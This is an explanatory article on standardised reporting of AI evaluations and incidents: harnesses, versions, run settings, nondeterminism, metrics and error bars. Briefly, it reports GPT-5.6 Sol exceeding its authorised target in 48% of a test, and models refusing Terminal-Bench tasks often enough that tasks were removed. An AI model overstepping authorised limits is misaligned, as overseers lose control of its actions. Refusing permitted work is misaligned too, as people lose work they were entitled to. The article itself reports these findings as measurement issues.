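# Standardised reporting of AI evaluation results and AI incidents

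## What evaluation reports and incident reports are for

Standardised reporting of AI evaluations and AI incidents means deciding in advance which facts a report must contain, and in what form, so that outside readers can understand it, check it and compare it with others. An evaluation report describes a planned test in which someone gives an AI system questions or tasks, scores its responses and publishes the result. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. Developers, government institutes, academics, journalists and volunteers write these reports, and most follow their own conventions.

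A 2023 dispute showed how much a model's test score can depend on the program used to run the test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public ranking of language models. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how people noticed that the top entry, Meta's LLaMA 65B, had a much lower score in the ranking than in Meta's own paper. Both scores were for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's staff reran the test with three programs. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with Stanford University's HELM, 63.6% with the code written by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, and 48.8% with the leaderboard's program, which came from the non-profit EleutherAI.

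All three programs gave the same model the same questions, but the surrounding text differed slightly. EleutherAI's program left out the line that named the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs also determined the model's answer differently. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The Berkeley code chose the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM used whatever word the model would produce next, so a model that produced "Zygote" got no credit, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the wording.

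No correction factor could have reconciled the figures, because EleutherAI's program scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower than HELM did but scored a much weaker model, GPT-NeoX-20B, nearly 8 points higher. The top models also changed order. Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B by 52.7% to 48.8% with EleutherAI's program, while LLaMA led by 63.7% to 57.1% with HELM. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their program to match the original. Until then, anyone who picked a model from the leaderboard was relying partly on a scoring rule they could not have worked out from the label "MMLU score".

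### The parts of each record

Suppose a hospital group wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. It hires a testing firm, which asks the chatbot 200 questions and reports that 84% of the answers were safe. This is an evaluation, a planned test that yields a result. If the questions and scoring method stay fixed so that others can use them on other models, they form a benchmark. The metric is the quantity the firm calculates from the scored answers, here the percentage that were safe. The harness is the software that feeds the questions to the chatbot and scores the replies. The grader decides whether each answer is safe, and may be a pharmacist, a simple program or another language model.

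The firm is independent of the company that built the chatbot, so its result is third-party. A first-party result comes from the developer, usually in a model report (also called a model card or system card), which describes a model and its tests. First-party and third-party scores for the same model can differ. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) noted that outside researchers had reported lower MMLU scores than developers did, for instance 65.22% against 71.8% for Google's Gemini. It also noted that many developers' papers gave too little detail about their prompts for an outsider to recreate them, so the cause of such a gap is unclear.

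Writers use the same evaluation terms in different ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). It warns that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. "Harness" also has two meanings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from the agent harness or scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps.

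Now suppose that the hospital group adopts the chatbot. A patient asks about a blood thinner, the chatbot gives twice the right dose, and the patient takes it and spends three days on a ward. That is an AI incident. OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that qualify an event:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
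- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If a pharmacist had caught the mistake before the patient swallowed anything, the OECD would call the event an AI hazard, one that could plausibly have led to an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also counts near harm as an incident. Legal definitions differ from both. Severity is how bad the harm is or could be. For example, a death is more severe than three days in hospital. Severity does not include how likely or frequent the harm is.

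Each fact in either record, such as the chatbot's version, the date, the grader or the severity, fills a field. A schema specifies which fields a record has, what each one means and what values it may take. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the ambiguity this prevents. A score of 0.31 is good on a metric for toxic language but poor on one for how often a model's code works at the first attempt. A field that records whether lower scores are better removes the ambiguity.

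### Repeating, interpreting, comparing

People who read that 84% of the chatbot's answers were safe may want to use the figure for different purposes. A second testing firm may want to reproduce the result, which requires the 200 questions, the exact version of the chatbot, the settings and instructions, the harness and the grader's rules, but not the reason for the test. The hospital's managers want to interpret the result, so they need to know what "safe" meant, whether the questions resembled the ones their patients ask, how dangerous the other 16% of answers were, and what a human pharmacist would have scored. A buyer choosing between this chatbot and a rival that scored 88% wants to compare the two figures, and needs to know whether both came from the same questions, graded in the same way under the same conditions.

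A report can serve one of these readers and fail the others. A developer can release code that reproduces a score exactly without explaining what the score measures, and a reader may understand a result but have no way to repeat it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, since the model, the scaffold or the test may be private. There can be good reasons for privacy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), mentions questions about weapons that would help an attacker, and test questions that lose their value once they leak into the training data of later models. A firm that gives ten chatbots the same secret test can still compare them fairly, even though nobody outside the firm can repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues,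 2026) accordingly treats reproducibility and comparability as separate signals, two of the four it computes for published results.

Comparison is the hardest of the three purposes to serve, because people disagree about which conditions should be equal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a current example of the problem seen in the LLaMA case. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, with the standard harness and with one adapted to OpenAI's own features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score at its maximum reasoning setting rose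 from 62.7% with the standard harness to 98.6% with the adapted one. At the low setting, it rose from 17.5% to 98.0%.

Both harnesses are reasonable. ARC Prize defends the standard one because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI prefers the settings its own products use, which it says best match what customers get. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that how far to fix the prompts and settings depends on the aim, because a prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about what the model could do. That seems right, and it means that no schema can settle which of two scores is the true one, though a report can state the conditions behind each score. ARC Prize has undertaken to publish both scores with labels, whereas in 2023 someone had to rerun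 the whole test to learn that the conditions differed.

Incident reports have the same three uses, but investigators have to reconstruct the event because nobody can or should repeat the overdose. They need the conversation itself, the version of the chatbot used that day and the original source of the story to confirm that the event happened and that the chatbot gave that dose. Interpreting the report depends on cause and severity. For example, a doctor may have seen and approved the advice, or the patient may already have been ill. Comparison is difficult because databases may count incidents differently. If forty patients got the same wrong dose from the same model, one database may record a single incident and another may record forty. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unanswered questions. Incident counts also lack a denominator. The testing firm knows that it asked 200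 questions, but a local newspaper doesn't know how many patients asked the chatbot about their medicines that year.

The hospital still needs both records. Tests check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that real use produces other failures. If none of the 200 questions concerned blood thinners, the 84% score did not measure the risk of the overdose.

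### From model cards to shared schemas

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) noted that machine learning had no standard way to document how well a model performs, whereas makers of electronic parts supplied datasheets with the results of tests under different conditions. It proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, including the model's details, intended use, metrics, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. Much of the motive was that models can make more errors for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The card was therefore meant to give scores for separate groups and combinations of groups, as well as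 overall. The sections were suggestions that developers could adapt. Developers adopted the name but varied the contents, and by 2025 McCaslin and colleagues found little consistency in the details that model reports gave about tests for dangerous capabilities.

The first incident records were private lists of AI failures, kept on Google Docs and GitHub by people who worked in technology, law and reputation management. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the AI Incident Database, which was meant as a searchable successor to those lists. One model for it was aviation, where investigators index past accidents in a shared database. McGregor partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. (Aviation uses the terms differently. An accident there involves substantial damage or loss of life, and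 an incident involves only a raised risk of an accident, which is closer to what the OECD calls a hazard.) The other model was the CVE list of publicly known software security flaws, which gives each flaw a number that everyone can cite.

Incident numbers serve the same purpose for AI by linking separate reports of one event, such as the 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that made up incident 3. For each report, the database recorded the title, source, author, submitter, two dates and the incident number, which are facts that few people would dispute. It let outside groups add their own categories because its host, the Partnership on AI, included companies and civil society organisations that found it hard to endorse anything jointly. This let the archive grow but postponed the question of how to compare its entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*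 (2024) reports that the collection holds more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names one other prominent database that is still maintained, AIAAIC, and notes that both rely mainly on news and trade media.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues called for researchers to report the result for every test item. Their example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but got darker-skinned women wrong 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. With item-by-item results, anyone can work out such a breakdown later, including by categories the original testers never considered. Yet an analysis they cited had found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. Burnell and colleagues blamed leaderboards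 that reward a single number, conference page limits, and researchers' fear that others would find flaws in their systems or publish first. One of their four recommendations concerned the benchmarks themselves, since a breakdown can't show how a system performs in situations the test items don't cover.

Shared formats appeared a couple of years later. STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and the OECD's common framework for incident reports both date from 2025. Every Eval Ever, a schema for evaluation results, and Evaluation Cards, which combines such results with facts about models and benchmarks, followed in 2026. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 distinct formats among the existing results they gathered. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until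 March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Good reports of poor tests

None of these formats can fix a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions people draw about risk. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, which found that an AI agent could fail despite following the instructions. This could happen if a task asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the automatic checks looked in one particular place. A tester could publish every prompt, setting and transcript from such a run, and the score would still understate what the agent can do. Readers could at least find the mismatch if the report included both the task and the check, but not from the score alone.

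Conversely, readers can misjudge a sound test because the report leaves something out. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can make a test more valuable, but outsiders can follow them only if the developer documents them well. Someone who saw only the benchmark's name and the score would compare it with multiple-choice scores, and would probably think the model weaker than it is.

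An incident record can also be complete but false, or leave out what the people who wrote it know. A volunteer could fill in every field about the overdose from one newspaper article that misreported what happened. The hospital's engineers might trace the error to a misread table of doses but publish only one line about a technical fault. The volunteer's entry would score much higher than theirs on a count of filled fields.

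## Recording the system, the test and the run

To repeat the 84% result, a second firm would have to recreate the chatbot, the 200 questions and the conditions under which the first firm asked them. Changing a single setting can move a score by more than the gap between rival models. Much of the evidence for this was found by accident, when someone got a score that did not match a published one and looked for the reason.

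### The model and how testers reach it

One product name may cover several models. ARC Prize's *Results* has two entries for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The September version scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and the 17 October version scored 78.1%. Another entry gives a single score for two variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, so readers can't tell from the entry which variant earned it. A record should therefore give the full version label. It should also give the test date, because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name.

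Testers either send requests to a company's hosted service or run the model on their own machines with serving software such as vLLM. Batzner and colleagues gave these two routes separate fields in their schema, because the same model can produce different results through different providers or different versions of the serving software. A single company may also offer several interfaces. OpenAI advises testers to use its newer Responses API instead of Chat Completions. The Responses API lets a tester keep the model's private reasoning between steps by passing on the previous response's identifier. Keeping this reasoning was one of the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

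The record should also cover safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block such requests. A refusal makes a model look less able in a test of ability and safer in a test of harmful behaviour. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 of their benchmark because models refused to do them, and they report that refusals account for many of the remaining errors.

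*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence reporting these results mentions safeguards only for Sol. If Astra had its safeguards on, they might explain part of the improvement. OpenAI could have removed this doubt by stating which safeguards each model had.

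### The test and its version

The answer format can determine whether a test detects progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI's report on its model o3 used a version in which each question had one correct choice, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to identify all the correct choices, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

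Someone reading only OpenAI's report would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may be about as high as scores can go in the easier, single-choice format. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. SecureBio's scores for human experts come from the harder format, and readers who compare them with models' single-choice scores will overrate the models.

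Benchmarks also change after publication. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks in all and fixed another 19, rewriting instructions, environments or the automatic checks. They now number each version according to what people with older results must do:

- If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the tasks or the agent's working conditions have changed, and testers must run everything again.
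- If the second number changes, only the checks have changed, and testers can regrade the outputs they saved.
- If the third number changes, old scores remain valid.

This helps only testers who recorded the complete version number, and they can regrade only if they kept the outputs. They also need to state which part of the benchmark they used. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize does not publish.

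The LLaMA 65B dispute showed why the exact prompt and the harness version matter. EleutherAI rewrote its program afterwards, so the program's name alone doesn't identify the scoring rule. Batzner and colleagues found a similar problem with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error over the text and N is the text's length. One program counted length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47. Another counted whole words and gave 8.79, although L was the same. Researchers use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If they measured the original with the first program and the compressed copy with the second, the copy would look damaged even if it wasn't.

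### The settings of the run

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Above zero, it draws at random, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. A random seed is a number that fixes the sequence of draws, so the same software can repeat them.

Token limits cap how much a model can write or how much of its earlier work it can use. Terminal-Bench's maintainers noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes failed because it reached its output limit. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and they think it might have helped. Sonnet 5's score therefore depends partly on a setting that readers could not infer from the names of the model and the benchmark.

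The reasoning budget, which developers often offer as a choice of levels, limits how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Its effect depends on the other settings. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the level made a large difference to the score with the standard harness. The model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at the low level. With the harness adapted to OpenAI's features, all six levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, the run at the maximum level also cost less than the run without reasoning ($26,098 compared with $49,791).

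A report has to give the number of attempts and the rule for combining them, because keeping the best of several attempts can raise a score considerably. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of solving it at least once in five. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of 98.98% with software called Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first. Claude Fable 5 then replayed any game with a score below 80, and the team kept the higher result. Because the team published this rule, readers can tell that the score comes from two models and includes second attempts.

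### Scaffolds and tools

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much an agent's score can depend on the scaffold. The model has to work out the rules of each game by playing it. ARC Prize's harness acts as a scaffold because it determines what information the model keeps between moves. In July 2026, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's two settings to avoid both losses.

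The gap persisted with the next models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with a harness adapted to Google's features and 49.8% with the standard one. The choice of harness also affects which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, but in ARC Prize's list of results it has 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 with 100.00%.

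That list has no column for the harness, which makes it easy to misread. It gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in under two months. The July score came from the standard harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness the improvement was about 55 points, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, while OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%.

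More elaborate scaffolds can raise scores further. In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, again with second attempts at games where it scored below 80.

The scaffold's effect varies by model, so no fixed adjustment can correct for it. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research. Claude Code was cheaper with both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it made one model much more accurate and the other less accurate. On another benchmark, CocoaBench, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster.

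Epoch AI, a research group, reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and scaffold. It adds that some scaffolds adjust the reasoning level in ways that the tester can't inspect or correct. In that case, an accurate entry for the reasoning budget is "set by the scaffold".

A list of tools should include internet access. SWE-bench Multilingual asks agents to fix real faults in public software, and the fixes are often available online or in the project's history. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reran the test with the history hidden and the network mostly blocked. Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point, Claude Opus 4.8's by 9.1 points and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 7.5. Cursor treats these differences as a rough measure of how much the leaked answers had helped. Two agents that score the same without these restrictions could therefore differ considerably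 in their ability to fix a new fault.

### Time, money and computing power

An agent can fail a task because it runs out of time or money. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize at one stage displayed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and it marked tasks as incorrect if a model had not produced an output. Both rules are defensible, but a reader who doesn't know them may assume that a missing system was never tested, or that a model answered wrongly when it didn't finish the task.

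The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing system, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Each task ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Container software has one setting for the resources it guarantees and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a brief surge in memory use could end a task. The leaderboard's system tolerated such surges.

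Anthropic then tested six levels of resources with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. System errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Success rates barely changed up to the threefold level, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, success rates rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory was now helping agents solve problems. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of statistics packages, which exhausted the memory under tight limits. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

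The difference between the strictest and the most generous setup was 6 points. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing power, raising the memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends recording both the guaranteed resources and the shutdown limit, and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the setups match. Its staff also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this.

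Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. This is probably better than just recording a tight limit, which testers would have to match exactly.

### Why identical settings can give different answers

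Even if the second firm copies every setting and uses a temperature of zero, which removes chance from the choice of words, the chatbot may give different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a common explanation for this is incomplete. The explanation was that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. But when a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, the results are identical to the last digit.

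The main cause is that serving software processes several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the processor divides up long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. The order matters because computers round their results. For example, if 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 is rounded to three significant figures after every step, adding from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. On a hosted service, batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at the time.

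These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. In one run the model writes "eggs", and in another "butter". The rest of the text builds on that word, so the two answers may end up very different. The same paper cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same tests at temperature zero.

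Hardware and numerical precision have similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared answers under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the most probable token always selected. With BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps few digits, between 53% and 100% of answers diverged, depending on the model and the test. A 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, largely eliminated the divergence.

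Engineers can also write the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In one trial, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers with ordinary serving software. The modified software gave the same answer every time but ran more slowly. Only whoever runs the model can make this change. Customers of a hosted service usually can't find out the batch size, so they can hope to reproduce an average score within some margin, but not every answer.

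Testers who run their own models should record the batch size, the precision and the hardware. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) describes three comparisons on coding tests, each meant to measure the effect of one setting, such as the type of GPU. Saved records showed that the batch size had also differed between runs, from 1 to 32, so the paper could not attribute the differences in results to that setting alone. Without those records, it might have given a false explanation.

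### Re-running published results

Batzner and colleagues checked how closely they could reproduce some published results. They took three models and fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM, re-ran the tests on their own machines and compared their scores with the official ones item by item. To pair up the items, they converted both sets of results to the same format and used content hashes, short codes computed from a text that are the same for identical texts. For each model and benchmark, they calculated the percentage of paired items with the same score.

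On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is consistent with random choice of tokens. The average score could have hidden the disagreement in the other 8%, since changes from right to wrong may cancel out changes from wrong to right.

The two runs of Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same thing, had no items in common. Both followed the same HELM recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the recipe selected different examples. The two average scores would have looked like results from the same test run twice, although the models had answered different questions.

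A third discrepancy came from the serving software. In a reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero. The new run produced actual answers, which scored low but above zero, so the official zero did not measure Pythia's ability.

Batzner and colleagues found the last two problems because HELM had published the individual questions and answers. The benchmark names and the recipe would not have exposed them. A good record should therefore include the items and the raw outputs wherever the tester can safely release them. Batzner and colleagues could not explain every smaller disagreement, and they note that the cause may be impossible to establish if the original testers did not record the serving details.

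### An example record

In this example, the hospital group now wants an agent to update patients' medicine lists. The testing firm tries it on 120 invented tasks in a dummy records system. The table shows a possible record of the test, with all names and numbers fictional. "Re-run" marks what a second tester needs to repeat the test, and "interpretation" marks what only helps readers understand the result. The firm does not know the serving details and states this in the record, because a blank could also mean that someone forgot to fill it in.

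| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Medley 3, build of 12 October 2026 | Re-run |
| Access route | Developer's hosted service, interface version 2 | Re-run |
| Serving software, batch size, precision and hardware | Unknown; the developer does not disclose them | Re-run |
| Safeguards | Standard filters on | Re-run |
| Benchmark | WardTasks 2.1.0, all 120 private tasks; the firm lends them to approved testers | Re-run |
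| Answer format | Agent edits a dummy record; a script compares it with the correct one | Re-run |
| Prompt | Full text in an attached file | Re-run |
| Harness | WardRunner 1.4.2, without changes | Re-run |
| Scaffold | MedAgent 0.9; keeps reasoning between steps and summarises history after 200,000 tokens | Re-run |
| Tools | Record search, record editor and dose calculator; no internet | Re-run |
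| Temperature | 1.0 | Re-run |
| Reasoning budget | High | Re-run |
| Token limit | 64,000 output tokens per step | Re-run |
| Attempts | Three per task; the score is the average of all three | Re-run |
| Random seed | 4417 for the order of tasks; the hosted service accepts no seed | Re-run |
| Time and cost limits | 60 minutes and $4 per attempt; an unfinished attempt counts as a failure | Re-run |
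| Computing resources | Two processor cores and 4 GB of memory guaranteed; shutdown at 12 GB | Re-run |
| Dates of the test | 3 to 5 November 2026 | Interpretation |
| Tester and funder | Independent testing firm; the hospital group paid | Interpretation |
| Purpose | To decide whether a pharmacist must check every change | Interpretation |
| Result | 252 of 360 attempts correct (70%) | Interpretation |
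| Reasons for failure | 93 wrong records, 11 time-outs and 4 refusals | Interpretation |
| Time and money spent | Median of 14 minutes per attempt; $612 in total | Interpretation |
| Human comparison | Two hospital pharmacists averaged 91% on the same tasks | Interpretation |
| Raw outputs | All 360 transcripts, with a content hash for each task | Interpretation |

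## Metrics, uncertainty and how a behaviour was detected

In the testing firm's trial, the agent that updates medicine lists got 252 of 360 attempts right, or 70%. To use that figure, the hospital group needs to know what the firm counted, how far chance could have moved the result, and how the firm decided that an attempt was right. For the agent, a script compared each edited list with the correct one. A script can't check the chatbot's answers to patients this way, so a person or a model has to judge whether each answer is safe, and either will sometimes be wrong.

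### What the number counts

Seven fields give a score its meaning. The table fills them in for the chatbot that gave safe answers to 84% of 200 questions.

| Field | Entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and formula | Safe-answer rate: safe answers divided by all answers, with refusals counted as safe | Assuming that the firm left refusals out |
| Direction | Higher is better | Taking 84% for a rate of dangerous answers |
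| Range | 0 to 100 | Confusing 0.84% with 84% |
| Unit | Percent; differences in percentage points | Reading "5% better than 80%" as 84% when it means 85% |
| Aggregation rule | Every question counts equally | Assuming that every medicine counts equally |
| Number of items | 200 questions | Trusting a score from 20 questions as much |
| Number of runs | One answer per question | Assuming an average of several attempts |

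The way results are aggregated can greatly change a figure. Batzner and colleagues found that about 2% of the results in their collection named the service that ran the model when every result counted equally, but the average was 27% when each of the 31 formats had equal weight. A single source, alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results, so it dominates a count of results but has much less weight in an average across formats. With the formats weighted equally, 77% of results identified the metric, but only 30% gave the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate.

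A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment Princeton researchers sent to NIST, argues that some agent failures are harmless, such as a result in the wrong format, while others are catastrophic, such as deleting a company's live database. A report therefore needs a separate severity rating.

### Converting one perplexity into another

Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 5.47 per token, or e^(L/T), and 8.79 per word, or e^(L/W), where L is the total prediction error and the text has T tokens and W words. Taking natural logarithms gives L/T = ln 5.47 = 1.699 and L/W = ln 8.79 = 2.174. Dividing the word figure by the token figure cancels L and leaves T/W, the number of tokens per word, which is 2.174/1.699 = 1.28. The conversion is therefore:

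perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(T/W)

For Llama-2-7B, 5.47 to the power of 1.28 is about 8.8.

This exponent doesn't apply to every model, because models split text into tokens differently. Batzner and colleagues also report perplexities of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word for OPT-6.7B, which imply only 1.05 tokens per word. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. The per-token comparison favours Llama because its total error is averaged over more tokens. The per-word comparison is fairer because both models are scored on the same number of words.

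EleutherAI's program reports perplexity per word, perplexity per byte and bits per byte. If a record lists only "perplexity", readers can't tell which measure was used. Even readers who know the unit need the number of tokens per word to convert between per-token and per-word scores, and the conversion works only if the total log-likelihood of the text is the same for both. That total would probably differ if two programs fed the text to the model in chunks of different lengths.

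### How far chance could move a score

The chatbot would probably have scored slightly differently on another 200 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error (SE) estimates how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

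SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of right answers and n is the number of questions. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has 198 items. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/198) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 63.6% to 76.4%. If testers drew fresh questions many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score.

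The firm can't use this formula with n = 360, because its agent tried only 120 different tasks, three times each. The formula would give a standard error of 2.4 points, which is too small. If every task had the same outcome all three times, the repeats would add no information and the standard error would be 4.2 points. The right figure is probably between the two. To find it, the firm should average the three attempts at each task, calculate the standard deviation of the 120 averages and divide it by √120. This calculation requires the results for each task, so readers who know only that 252 of 360 attempts succeeded can't do it.

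Repeated attempts at each question reduce the uncertainty in a model's score only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with a single attempt, two attempts at each question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so only more questions can reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the variation between attempts, but Miller advises against this because it can change what the test measures. In another example, setting it to zero raises a model's expected score on true-or-false questions from 67% to 75%.

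Related questions also make a test less informative than it looks. Suppose the chatbot's 200 questions cover 40 medicines, with five questions on each. If the chatbot confuses one medicine with another, it may get all five wrong. Miller's formula for such clusters is:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

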